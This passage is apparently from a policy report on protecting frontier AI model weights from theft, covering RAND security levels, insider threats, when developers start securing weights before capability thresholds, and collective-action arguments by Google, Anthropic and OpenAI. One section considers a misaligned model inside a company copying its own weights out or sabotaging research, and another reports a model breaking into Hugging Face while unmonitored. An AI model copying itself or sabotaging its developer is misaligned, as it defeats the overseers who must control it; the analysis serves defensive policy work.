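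Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, but that is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A state that had copied a model would have strong reasons to hide it, unlike friendly testers, who disclose what they find.

### How AI changes attack and defence

RAND ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. An AI model that is good at hacking reduces the need for all three, so a small group may be able to do what once took a much larger team. AsiaOne reports that the hackers suspected of breaching US agencies used a tool that can automate attacks and helps them target multiple organisations.

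AI is likely to narrow the gap between criminal gangs and states most for attacks on software, because it does not give gangs a state's legal powers or spies inside the company.

RAND's scores describe how feasible each attack was in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. A company that adopted every SL3 measure on the 2024 list might therefore no longer stop the criminals and insiders that SL3 is supposed to stop. Google's recommendations follow RAND's goals instead of its lists of measures, so Google's SL3 should become more demanding as attackers improve.

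Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, detect intrusions and respond faster. OpenAI believes this gives them a temporary advantage. More than 100 signatories of an open letter in August also said that the time to strengthen defences is limited, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

IFP is more pessimistic, because attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders have to test changes, approve them and install them across many systems. AI developers have one advantage over most defenders, which is that they have their newest models before anyone else and can use them to search their own systems for weaknesses. But this requires trusting a model with detailed knowledge of the defences around it.

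### Why insiders fit the scale poorly

RAND ranks attacker classes on a single scale, where each class has all the abilities of those below it. This works fairly well for outsiders, but OC3 includes both employees and crime syndicates, and an employee with almost no budget may have access that a syndicate would struggle to obtain.

How dangerous an insider is depends on their job and who backs them. Someone who maintains the servers that hold the weights is a greater threat than someone who can only query the model. If a foreign state recruits either of them, the operation has state resources and belongs in OC4 or OC5. A system at SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee acting alone, but RAND does not claim that it would stop one working for an intelligence service. Anthropic set a lower requirement when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

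RAND's scale also measures little besides protection against theft, so a company could reach SL5 without addressing what its own executives might do with the model. An insider who can use an automated researcher without restrictions does not need to copy it, and one who secretly alters the model may do more damage than a thief. Anthropic separately advises the industry to control how even the most privileged staff use and modify models.

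Government help raises a related problem, because the agencies best able to help a developer reach SL5 would also learn a great deal about how it protects its models. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the hostile state is foreign, and notes that a company would find it much harder to resist the intelligence services of the country it operates in.

### The model as an insider

A model that tries to copy itself can't be ranked by budget or team size. It is already inside the company, where many copies may be writing code and running experiments at once. Background checks don't apply to it, and its abilities can change with each new version. A running model does not automatically have permission to read the file containing its weights, but a developer may give it broad access to other systems for research.

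Many defences against spies would also help against a misaligned model. A cap on outgoing data works the same whether a person or a model tries to send the weights out. The Task Force's draft confines experiments run by AI models to environments outside the weight enclaves. But Thiergart and colleagues left measures specifically for misaligned models to later versions. Protection against copying would also do little to stop a model that stayed where it was and sabotaged the company's research.

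Thiergart does not believe any design could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely. She supports strong containment because it would give people time to find better solutions. How much time is unknown, and RAND's scale can't be used to estimate it because RAND's experts judged what human attackers could do.

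## Securing weights before a threshold is known to be crossed

A developer usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold some time after the weights exist, and building strong security can take longer than the warning period that tests provide. If the developer starts that work only after confirming the crossing, a thief has a long time to act. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both tightened protection before confirming that a model had crossed a threshold, because they could not rule it out. Neither case concerned thresholds for AI research automation, which are harder to test for and where the likely thieves are more capable.

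### Why the finding comes late

Weights exist from the first day of training, and the developer saves checkpoints that someone could steal before the full tests are run. Google requires its full assessment only before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it also runs lighter checks after later rounds of training. Researchers inside the company may be using the model well before that first release.

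The delay can be longer for AI research, because some thresholds depend on the pace of a whole company's progress. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July 2026 had crossed the company's threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If the July models had crossed it, their weights had been on the company's servers for about four months before the announcement.

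A thief can also take a model that is still below the threshold and improve it. Suppose a rival steals a model that its developer needs six more months to bring to the threshold, and the rival works at half the developer's pace. The developer's model would cross the threshold six months after the theft, and the stolen copy would cross after about a year. Security introduced when the developer's model crossed would be too late to affect the copy.

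In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic left headroom in its tests in case someone stole a model in the following months and developed it further. But it considered only improvements that a moderately resourced group could make without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state with its own AI laboratories could do more, and Anthropic admitted that such future effects were very difficult to estimate.

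### How early the work must start

Suppose a company needs 18 months to build the security that a threshold requires, and its tests give 6 months' warning before a model crosses that threshold. To finish in time, the company must start work 12 months before the warning.

| Work on security starts | Security is ready |
|---|---|
| 12 months before the warning | On the day the model crosses |
| At the warning | 12 months after the model crosses |
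| When the model crosses | 18 months after |
| When the company confirms the crossing, four months later | 22 months after |

In the first row, the work begins before any test has shown anything unusual, so the company has to act on a forecast or a standing policy. The figures are invented, but 18 months is shorter than published estimates for SL5, the highest level, which range from two to five years.

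Developers often express their margin in terms of capability instead of months. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold "scaling buffer", which is easiest to understand as a multiple of effective computing power. If effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, as it has recently for leading models, a sixfold margin lasts about eight months. To get 18 months' warning, the company would need a margin of about 58-fold (15^1.5).

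If automated research doubled the pace, the sixfold margin would last only four months, and 18 months' warning would require a margin of more than 3,000-fold. AI might also speed up some of the security work, such as finding flaws in software, but it would probably do less to speed up making new chips or constructing secure buildings.

Predicting a model's capabilities even a short way ahead is also hard. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

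### When each company's duty begins

| Framework | What starts the response | When stronger security is due |
|---|---|---|
| Google 3.1, acceleration | An alert threshold below the CCL | After use of the model has sped up AI progress |
| Google 3.1, automation | An alert threshold below the CCL | Once the model can do the work |
| OpenAI, High | The model "appears likely" to cross | During development, on the stricter reading |
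| OpenAI, Critical | A forecast that the model will reach Critical | During development |
| Anthropic 2.2, since replaced | Failure to show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Before Anthropic deploys or stores the model, with interim measures if necessary |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress, or its models can replace its research staff | No date for a higher level of weight security |

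Google designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert threshold and the CCL therefore depends on the time between tests. For security, though, the margin needs to cover the time it takes to build the protections. If Google tests more often, a smaller margin is enough to avoid missing the CCL, but its security engineers may get less warning.

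If a model that triggers an alert is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google's response plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. But a company that needs 18 months to build its defences loses some of that time whenever it waits for a later alert.

At the acceleration threshold, Google's recommendation of SL3 also applies only after progress has sped up, because the threshold covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate it. Google can reduce the delay by treating a small speed-up in its own research as a warning of a large one. The automation threshold is easier to catch in time because it concerns what a model can do, which a test could in principle reveal before anyone uses the model for research.

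As written, OpenAI's framework has the earliest trigger. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and it extends the extra protections for Critical models to those it forecasts will become Critical. It may also pick a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. But OpenAI makes these forecasts itself and doesn't explain its method. It also hasn't published the Critical standard for self-improvement, so outsiders cannot tell what its engineers should be building in the meantime.

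Anthropic's older policy dealt most directly with uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. It required the company to treat a model as having crossed unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. For AI research, the policy also set an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or come close, by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

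If security was not ready, that policy allowed Anthropic to use a faster substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built only for them. If no substitute worked, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic applied its rule for uncertain cases when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this capability but could not rule it out, so it activated ASL-3, which brought stronger protection against both weight theft and misuse by customers.

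Anthropic had anticipated such a case in its policy, writing that there might be a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not dismiss the risk. The same rule called for a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic could act quickly because it had started early. When it published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, many of the security measures were already in place. It expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A company that started preparing in May 2025 could not have met the same standard that month.

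The deadline may also have pressured Anthropic to weaken the standard, since the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered only a week before the release. A company that can rewrite its own standard can meet a deadline by requiring less.

### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI faced similar doubt about the cyber capability of Astra, a model it had not yet released. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that this capability was Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given only a high-level goal.

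OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day, along with its partial pause and the stricter controls. These included encrypted weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready, as the framework required.

OpenAI then had to move its work to the new controls piece by piece. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused and that safety and alignment work would move first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. OpenAI later wrote in the system card that it had initially allowed only limited internal use of the model as a coding agent.

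The doubt about Astra caused some but not all of this delay. OpenAI links its two-week pause in some training to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The two problems overlapped, so OpenAI's account does not show how much delay the precaution alone caused.

On 1 September, less than four weeks after the first conclusion, OpenAI found that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had built a chain of attacks that, when a hardened browser opened a file, broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

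OpenAI strengthened protection for Astra's weights several weeks sooner than if it had waited to be certain that the model had crossed the threshold. But it introduced the new controls after the model existed, so the weights still had weaker protection for a time. Anthropic had most of its standard ready when doubt arose about whether a threshold had been crossed, while OpenAI was still defining parts of its own in the weeks that followed.

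### What carries over to AI research

Both companies showed that they would act when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes this as a general practice and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. The rule is not specific to weapons or hacking, so a developer could also apply it to automated research.

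It would be harder to know when to start securing weights for an AI research threshold than for a hacking threshold, though. A working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence of a model's hacking ability, and experts can obtain that evidence in days. No single task shows that a model has doubled a company's rate of progress, and even good results on research tasks don't settle whether it has.

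The protection needed for a model that can automate research is also further from ready than ASL-3 was. Anthropic had defined the goals of ASL-3 and many of its measures in advance. Google and Anthropic both recommend about SL4 for research automation, and no public evidence shows that any developer could put that in place within weeks.

A pause would also be more disruptive. OpenAI could hold back some work on Astra while other models stayed in use, but a company that relies on one model for most of its research would slow all its work by restricting that model. The same model would help build its successor, so each week of delay would set the company back further, at the time when the weights were most worth stealing.

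On 10 February 2026, before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. But it added that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that the necessary assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had reported the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5.

The early checkpoint may be part of the reason. As long as models could not do two- to eight-hour software tasks, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds without other evidence. Once models could do those tasks, it had to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which is a much broader question.

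Anthropic responded by doing some of the work that the threshold required without finding that a model had crossed it. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine how a model might undermine the company or its safeguards, and how well Anthropic can prevent this. Anthropic published the first promised report in February, for Claude Opus 4.6.

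This was a sensible way to avoid relying entirely on a close judgment. It added little to the weight security Anthropic needed, because AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 protection, which Anthropic already applied to its most powerful models. The approach would not have worked for AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, because a report about a model's possible misbehaviour does not stop a state from copying the weights. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced both thresholds, so it never had to decide what to do if it was unsure whether a model had crossed AI R&D-5.

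### Three ways to start earlier

One option is a wider safety margin, where the company requires the stronger security once a model reaches a trigger set below the dangerous capability. Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks was a good example, because outsiders could understand it and a test could measure it. Margins work well if the security takes a few months to build. If it takes 18 months, the trigger would have to be so far below the dangerous capability that reaching it would barely help predict when that capability would arrive.

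Another option is to give every frontier model the same strong protection from its first checkpoint, whatever the tests show. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies a modest version of this to all unreleased weights. With such a default, a developer doesn't need to detect the threshold in time, unless crossing it requires more security than the default provides. The default also protects weaker models that a thief might steal and improve.

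If Google made SL3 its default, for example, it would no longer matter for weight security that its acceleration threshold is crossed only after the effect has occurred. But the timing problem would return at SL4, and a company would still have to decide which models count as frontier.

The remaining option is to base security on a forecast of when the threshold will be crossed. A company that wants to be ready for fast progress has to plan for an early date it considers plausible, even if a later date is more likely. Anthropic's early date for automating or dramatically accelerating research is the start of 2027, so if the right security takes 18 months to build, work on it should have started around the middle of 2025.

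OpenAI has used forecasts in this way, though with short notice. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that in December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, with measures aimed largely at cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High risk for cyberattacks. Two months may be enough to train a model to refuse harmful requests or to assign more staff to watch for misuse, but not to rebuild a data centre.

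Forecasts of a model's capabilities can also be too low. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Developers also have a commercial reason to expect dangerous capabilities later, because an earlier date would require them to pay for stronger security sooner.

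These options work best together. A company can by default apply the protection it can already sustain, and use forecasts to decide when to start slow projects, such as secure buildings and special hardware. It can then switch on the strictest controls when it cannot rule out that a particular model has crossed the threshold. This "cannot rule out" rule is much less useful by itself, because a company can only switch on controls that engineers have already built.

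### The cost of acting early

The main objection to securing weights early is that some of the effort goes to models that turn out to be harmless. It slows researchers and uses money and engineers that could go to other safety work. If tests are too weak to show that a model is below a threshold, the doubt may also never be resolved, and every new model would need the strictest protection, which thresholds were meant to avoid.

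Much of the reply relies on IFP and the SL5 Task Force's proposed compromise of building the protection before anyone has to work under it. The company will have spent money too soon if the dangerous model arrives later than expected. But if the model arrives earlier than expected and the work has not started, the company has to choose between a long pause and weak protection.

Securing systems late is also expensive. OpenAI wrote that its rush to secure its research environments in August 2026 had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, but gave no separate figure for protecting weights. Some of the costs would have arisen whenever the work was done, but planned work would probably have caused fewer interruptions.

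An invented example shows how a company might weigh the restrictions themselves. Suppose strict isolation slows research by 20%, and the company leads its foreign rivals by eight months. Starting isolation six months early delays research by 1.2 months. If a theft would erase the whole lead, starting early is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft during those six months by at least 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8).

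That calculation leaves out harm from a stolen model, which would justify acting earlier, and the chance to rebuild the lead after a theft, which would make the loss smaller. It also assumes that the isolation works.

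## Google DeepMind's call for industry-wide adoption

Google DeepMind argues that SL4 for a model that can automate AI research will protect society only if every leading developer adopts it. This is partly right, because when several companies hold equally capable models, a thief who fails at one can try the next. But a company ahead of the others gets the full benefit of its own defences. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises also depend on what rivals do. Several laws now deal with how developers secure their models, but none requires a specific level on RAND's scale.

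### How Google words the appeal

In version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google recommends SL4 at its automation threshold but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It attaches no such condition to SL3 at the acceleration threshold. In the chapter on misuse, Google also writes that its recommended levels will work only if the whole field applies them and will be "of limited social utility if not". A footnote extends this caveat to AI research, so it covers both thresholds.

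Google DeepMind has made this argument since at least 4 February 2025, when it announced version 2.0 of its safety framework. It called security a "collective-action problem" because the value to society of one developer's measures would fall significantly if other developers did not take them too. It asked all frontier developers to work together on stronger security and to speed up work on common standards.

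The 2026 framework repeats the claim that security measures lose value when other developers don't adopt them, and adds the stronger claim that the measures work only if everyone adopts them. The difference matters to a company deciding what to spend, because a measure may still be worth its cost if it loses half its value when rivals ignore it, but not if it loses all of it.

Google also varies whom it addresses, sometimes the "industry as a whole" and sometimes "all relevant organizations". The narrower group makes more sense, since a start-up with a weak model cannot undermine anyone else's security. But Google does not define which organizations are relevant, set a date, or propose a way to check whether others have complied.

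The framework describes the safety and security of frontier models as "a global public good". Economists use that term for something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Companies tend to supply too little of such goods, because each pays its own costs but gets only part of the benefit. Google is trying to solve that problem by persuading other companies to act.

### What one company's effort achieves

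Simple arithmetic can test the claim. If three developers hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 30% chance of having its weights stolen over some period, the chance that all three models stay safe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 66%.

The chance of at least one theft falls to 53% if one company cuts its own risk to 5%, and to 14% if all three do. These figures are invented, as are those in the table, which adds two other ways of counting.

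| Companies that cut their risk to 5% | Chance of at least one theft, if the risks are independent | Chance of a theft, if one thief makes one attempt on the weakest company | Average number of companies that lose their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 30% | 0.90 |
| One | 53% | 30% | 0.65 |
| Two | 37% | 30% | 0.40 |
| All three | 14% | 5% | 0.15 |

If the risks are independent, one company's effort lowers the chance that at least one copy is stolen by the cut in its own risk times the chance that every rival's copy stays safe. Here, that is 25 percentage points × 0.49, or about 12 points. Google's claim that the measures work only if everyone adopts them is therefore too strong for this case.

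The benefit shrinks quickly as more companies hold the same capability. With ten companies, each with a 30% risk, the chance that the other nine all stayed safe would be 4%, so one company's effort would lower the overall risk by about one percentage point. If any developer released an equally capable model openly, protecting the other models would no longer keep the capability from anyone.

Google's stronger claim is most plausible if a thief targets the company with the weakest security. Extra security at one company then only diverts the thief to another, and the overall risk does not fall until the last company acts. A patient state that needs just one copy of the weights might well behave this way. But it would have to know which company was weakest, and a company's security is hard to judge from outside.

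The last column supports the opposite conclusion. If there are several thieves and each new holder of the weights adds to the danger, each company's effort has its full benefit regardless of what its rivals do. For example, one state might steal a model for its own laboratories, and a criminal gang might later steal another to sell.

Some benefits of securing weights also depend little on what rivals do. Google intends its security measures to prevent unauthorized changes to weights as well as theft. A saboteur who tampered with Gemini would harm the people who rely on it, even if every other company's weights had already been stolen.

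### Leaders and followers

If only one company has the model, its own effort lowers the risk of theft from 30% to 5%. This 25-point reduction is about twice what the same effort achieves when two rivals hold equal models.

A lead is usually temporary, so suppose one company alone has a model for six months and two rivals then match it for the next six. Each company with such a model has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen in each half-year, or 5% with strong security. The chance of at least one theft during the year is 76% if no company strengthens security, 56% if only the leader does, from the start, and 67% if only one of the rivals does.

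The leader's effort is therefore worth more than twice as much as a follower's. It also protects the model when stealing it would help a thief most, because the same capability is not available anywhere else. A follower can more fairly object that its security achieves little until others act. But a company may not know whether it is leading or following, because rivals do not announce every model they are training.

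Whether a company can be persuaded to adopt strong security may depend on how many others already have. If the risks are independent, the first of three equal companies to act cuts the overall risk by about 12 percentage points, the second by 17 and the third by 23. Suppose each company would adopt strong security only if doing so cut the overall risk by at least 15 points. No company would want to go first, but once one had, the second and then the third would have reason to follow.

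Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each player will cooperate if it is sure the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. If each company demanded a cut of 30 points, no example or promise from its rivals could change its decision, and only an outside rule could.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the more pessimistic description, a prisoner's dilemma, to slowing AI development. US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The same fear applies to SL4, because strict security slows research. Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma over SL4 depends on how much it would slow their research, and no company has published a figure for that.

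### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic also calls this a collective action problem, and gives it as the reason for its 2026 rewrite. Its earlier policy had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The new policy starts from the total risk that all developers create. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, that company would lose its ability to do safety research and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

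Google argues that a company's security does less good when rivals are careless, while Anthropic argues that stopping to build safeguards lets careless rivals get ahead. The theft calculation tests only Google's claim. Anthropic's depends on how much the safeguards would slow it down and whether the world is better off with Anthropic in the lead. Any developer could say the world is better off with it in the lead, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence.

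Anthropic's answer to the problem is a set of competitor-contingent commitments, which bind it only in certain situations, depending on its rivals. It hopes these will help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom". The two that can delay its own work fit the arithmetic fairly well. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and a sole leader's security cuts the risk of theft by the full 25 points. The other applies when every equally capable competitor is careful, and the last of three companies to act cuts the risk by 23 points. If one rival is careful and another is not, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic's effort would still cut the risk by about 17 points.

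The promise to match careful rivals would also fail if every company made it, because each would wait for strong evidence that all the others had acted. At least one company has to act first, without a guarantee that the others will follow.

Good evidence about weight security may be hard to get. Anthropic hopes that other developers will invest in "legible" demonstrations of their safety, meaning ones that outsiders can understand and check. A company can publish test results for a model's behaviour fairly easily, but publishing details of how it protects its weights would help an attacker. An auditor could confirm the company's security level without revealing those details, though rivals would have to accept the auditor's judgement.

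It is also unclear whether the two promises already apply. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold, but it based this finding on its overall pace of progress, not on a particular model. The promise for a company in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply before such a model exists.

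Anthropic has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if it costs no more, which could help good safeguards spread. For instance, if another company found a cheap way to limit outgoing data, Anthropic might improve its own security the same way. SL4 as a whole is unlikely to be cheap, so the promise suits single measures better than whole security levels.

### Companies that need not guard against each other

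Anthropic sees a further benefit in joint action, because companies in a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A rival that stole a model would have to follow the same safety rules as its owner.

An agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might leave the required security level roughly where it was, because the most capable attackers these American companies are likely to face are foreign states. The level could fall substantially only if the agreement also covered developers in the countries most likely to steal model weights.

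Even then, a company would rely on the regime to control what a thief did after stealing the weights. It would still have commercial reasons to stop a rival from taking its most valuable asset. The exemption is therefore best understood as a limit on what safety requires, and companies could still choose to protect more.

Anthropic might find that AI systems such as its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and justify going ahead partly because other developers would create much of that risk anyway. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

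### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Its argument, which is close to Google's, is that such a model could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

One of OpenAI's conditions is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is easiest to defend if the rival's model is already available to anyone. If the rival's weights are merely poorly secured, they may not have been stolen yet, and a second poorly secured model would add to the risk.

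OpenAI must also confirm what the rival has done, which should make the clause hard to use for weight security. OpenAI can test whether a rival's public model refuses dangerous requests, but it cannot inspect the rival's servers. The clear exception is an open release, where the weights are plainly unprotected.

A rival's safeguards can also influence OpenAI when this clause doesn't apply. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other companies protect similar models. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave this comparison. The comparison is part of deciding whether OpenAI has met its requirements, while the clause's conditions apply when OpenAI openly changes them.

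In its best-known decision so far, however, OpenAI slowed its scaling in August 2026 without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This shows that a leading company can bear a considerable delay alone, though it doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a model that could automate research.

### Whether matching rivals keeps security low

Google can judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This rule could keep every company's security low. Suppose three developers each guard an automated researcher at SL3. If all of them use Google's rule, each can cite the other two as justification, and none has to move to the SL4 that Google recommends. This is a realistic worry because a Financial Times report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

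In this case, each company keeps its current standards, and every assessment comes out as acceptable. Stelling and colleagues raised a different problem, in which one company lowers its standards and others follow.

Google's best reply is that a company gains little by going further alone. That holds if a thief will pick the weakest target, but if the risks are independent, the company would be giving up a risk reduction of about 12 points. The reply is also a poor one for a company in the lead, which has no equal to match.

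Another reply is that matching can also raise standards. If Google compared itself with the best-protected similar model, and one company protected such a model at SL4, Google would have to do the same. Committing to that comparison would remove much of the objection and would itself require no security engineering, although Google would give up some of its freedom to decide.

OpenAI's clause is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival. If every company followed that rule, the one with the weakest safeguards could not relax them, because it would have no weaker rival to cite. The clause still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards towards those of a careless company that follows no rule.

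Anthropic must discuss its competitors' safeguards when its case depends on them, which would at least make such a situation visible. Disclosure does not itself improve security, but it gives governments and the public a reason to ask why no developer has reached the recommended level.

### Calls for shared rules

Developers have increasingly asked for outside help. A July 2026 letter called for tools to help the world "pace" AI development, referring in particular to AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with support from a third party.

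OpenAI has since written that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" and that shared standards should also cover when development slows or stops. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for such standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under this proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each capability threshold before going further.

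*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of that post, notes that a company holding back alone can lose ground, whereas under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Given the arithmetic, companies need this assurance. But the first check OpenAI proposes concerns how well people can monitor a model, not how well a company guards its weights. OpenAI also has not specified where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass.

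### Laws and industry bodies

Of the existing rules, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about attackers. Companies that sign it must set a security goal naming the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and must take measures to protect unreleased weights. The Code does not prescribe a RAND security level. It treats self-improvement as one possible cause of loss of control and sets no separate threshold for automated research.

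The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available for download. Protecting the weaker model would keep little from a thief, who could download the better one. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The EU's AI Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, but it leaves the detail to instruments such as the Code.

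California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company, and to follow what they publish. The law specifies no security level and no threshold for AI research, so a developer can comply with a modest plan as long as it carries the plan out.

The law's definition of harm may also fit automated research poorly. OpenAI's compliance document for California's law and the EU Code describes the risks covered as including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But the main danger from a stolen model that can do AI research is that it would help the thief build more powerful systems over months or years. Any disaster might come much later and involve a different model, so it would be hard to trace to the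 theft.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, including how they protect their models, and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not set a RAND security level or a threshold for AI research automation either.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit backed by leading AI laboratories. OpenAI works with other companies through the Forum to develop a shared understanding of threats from cyber misuse, and Google lists the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework. The Forum could be a natural place for companies to agree on a common security level and on how to show they have reached it. But it is a voluntary body and cannot compel members or other companies to adopt that level.

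In the United States, two 2026 proposals would move more of this work to the federal government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends a national framework based on what the state laws have in common, with a stronger role for CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. In an October follow-up, OpenAI called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. A national framework built on the state laws would make the rules uniform but would not by itself add a security level that those laws lack.

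*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that the standards agency NIST work with national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would be based on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would publish them within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

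| Measure | Requirement on weights | Security level | Automated AI research | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Set a security goal and protect unreleased weights | None; the company names the attackers | Covered through loss of control | Binding on companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | None | No threshold | Law |
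| New York's RAISE Act | Publish how the company protects its models | None | No threshold | Law |
| Frontier Model Forum | None that binds members | None | No threshold | Voluntary cooperation |
| Federal hazard scale | Safeguards that the government would set for each hazard level | A new scale | Could come under loss of control | Proposal |

The hazard scale comes closest to what Google is asking for, because it would apply one standard to every developer and have outsiders check it. Its stated subjects are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the agencies would have to decide whether a model that automates research belongs on the scale. If they left such models out, they could set strict rules for a model that helps with weapons and none for one that could help a thief build that weapons-capable model.

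The existing laws are more useful for the promises that depend on what rivals do. Published plans give Anthropic some of the evidence it needs to judge whether its competitors are careful, and OpenAI can use them to check what a rival claims to do. The plans would help more if companies had to state which attackers their defences should stop, as the EU Code specifies, and let an auditor confirm the answer.

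American law cannot set security requirements for a laboratory in China. If a Chinese developer built an equally capable model itself, securing American weights would no longer deny China that capability, though it could still keep the weights from criminals and other states. Anthropic wants third parties to oversee all relevant developers and wants countries to harmonise their rules, including the standard of evidence. It also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, which is sensible as long as their models are too weak to be worth stealing.
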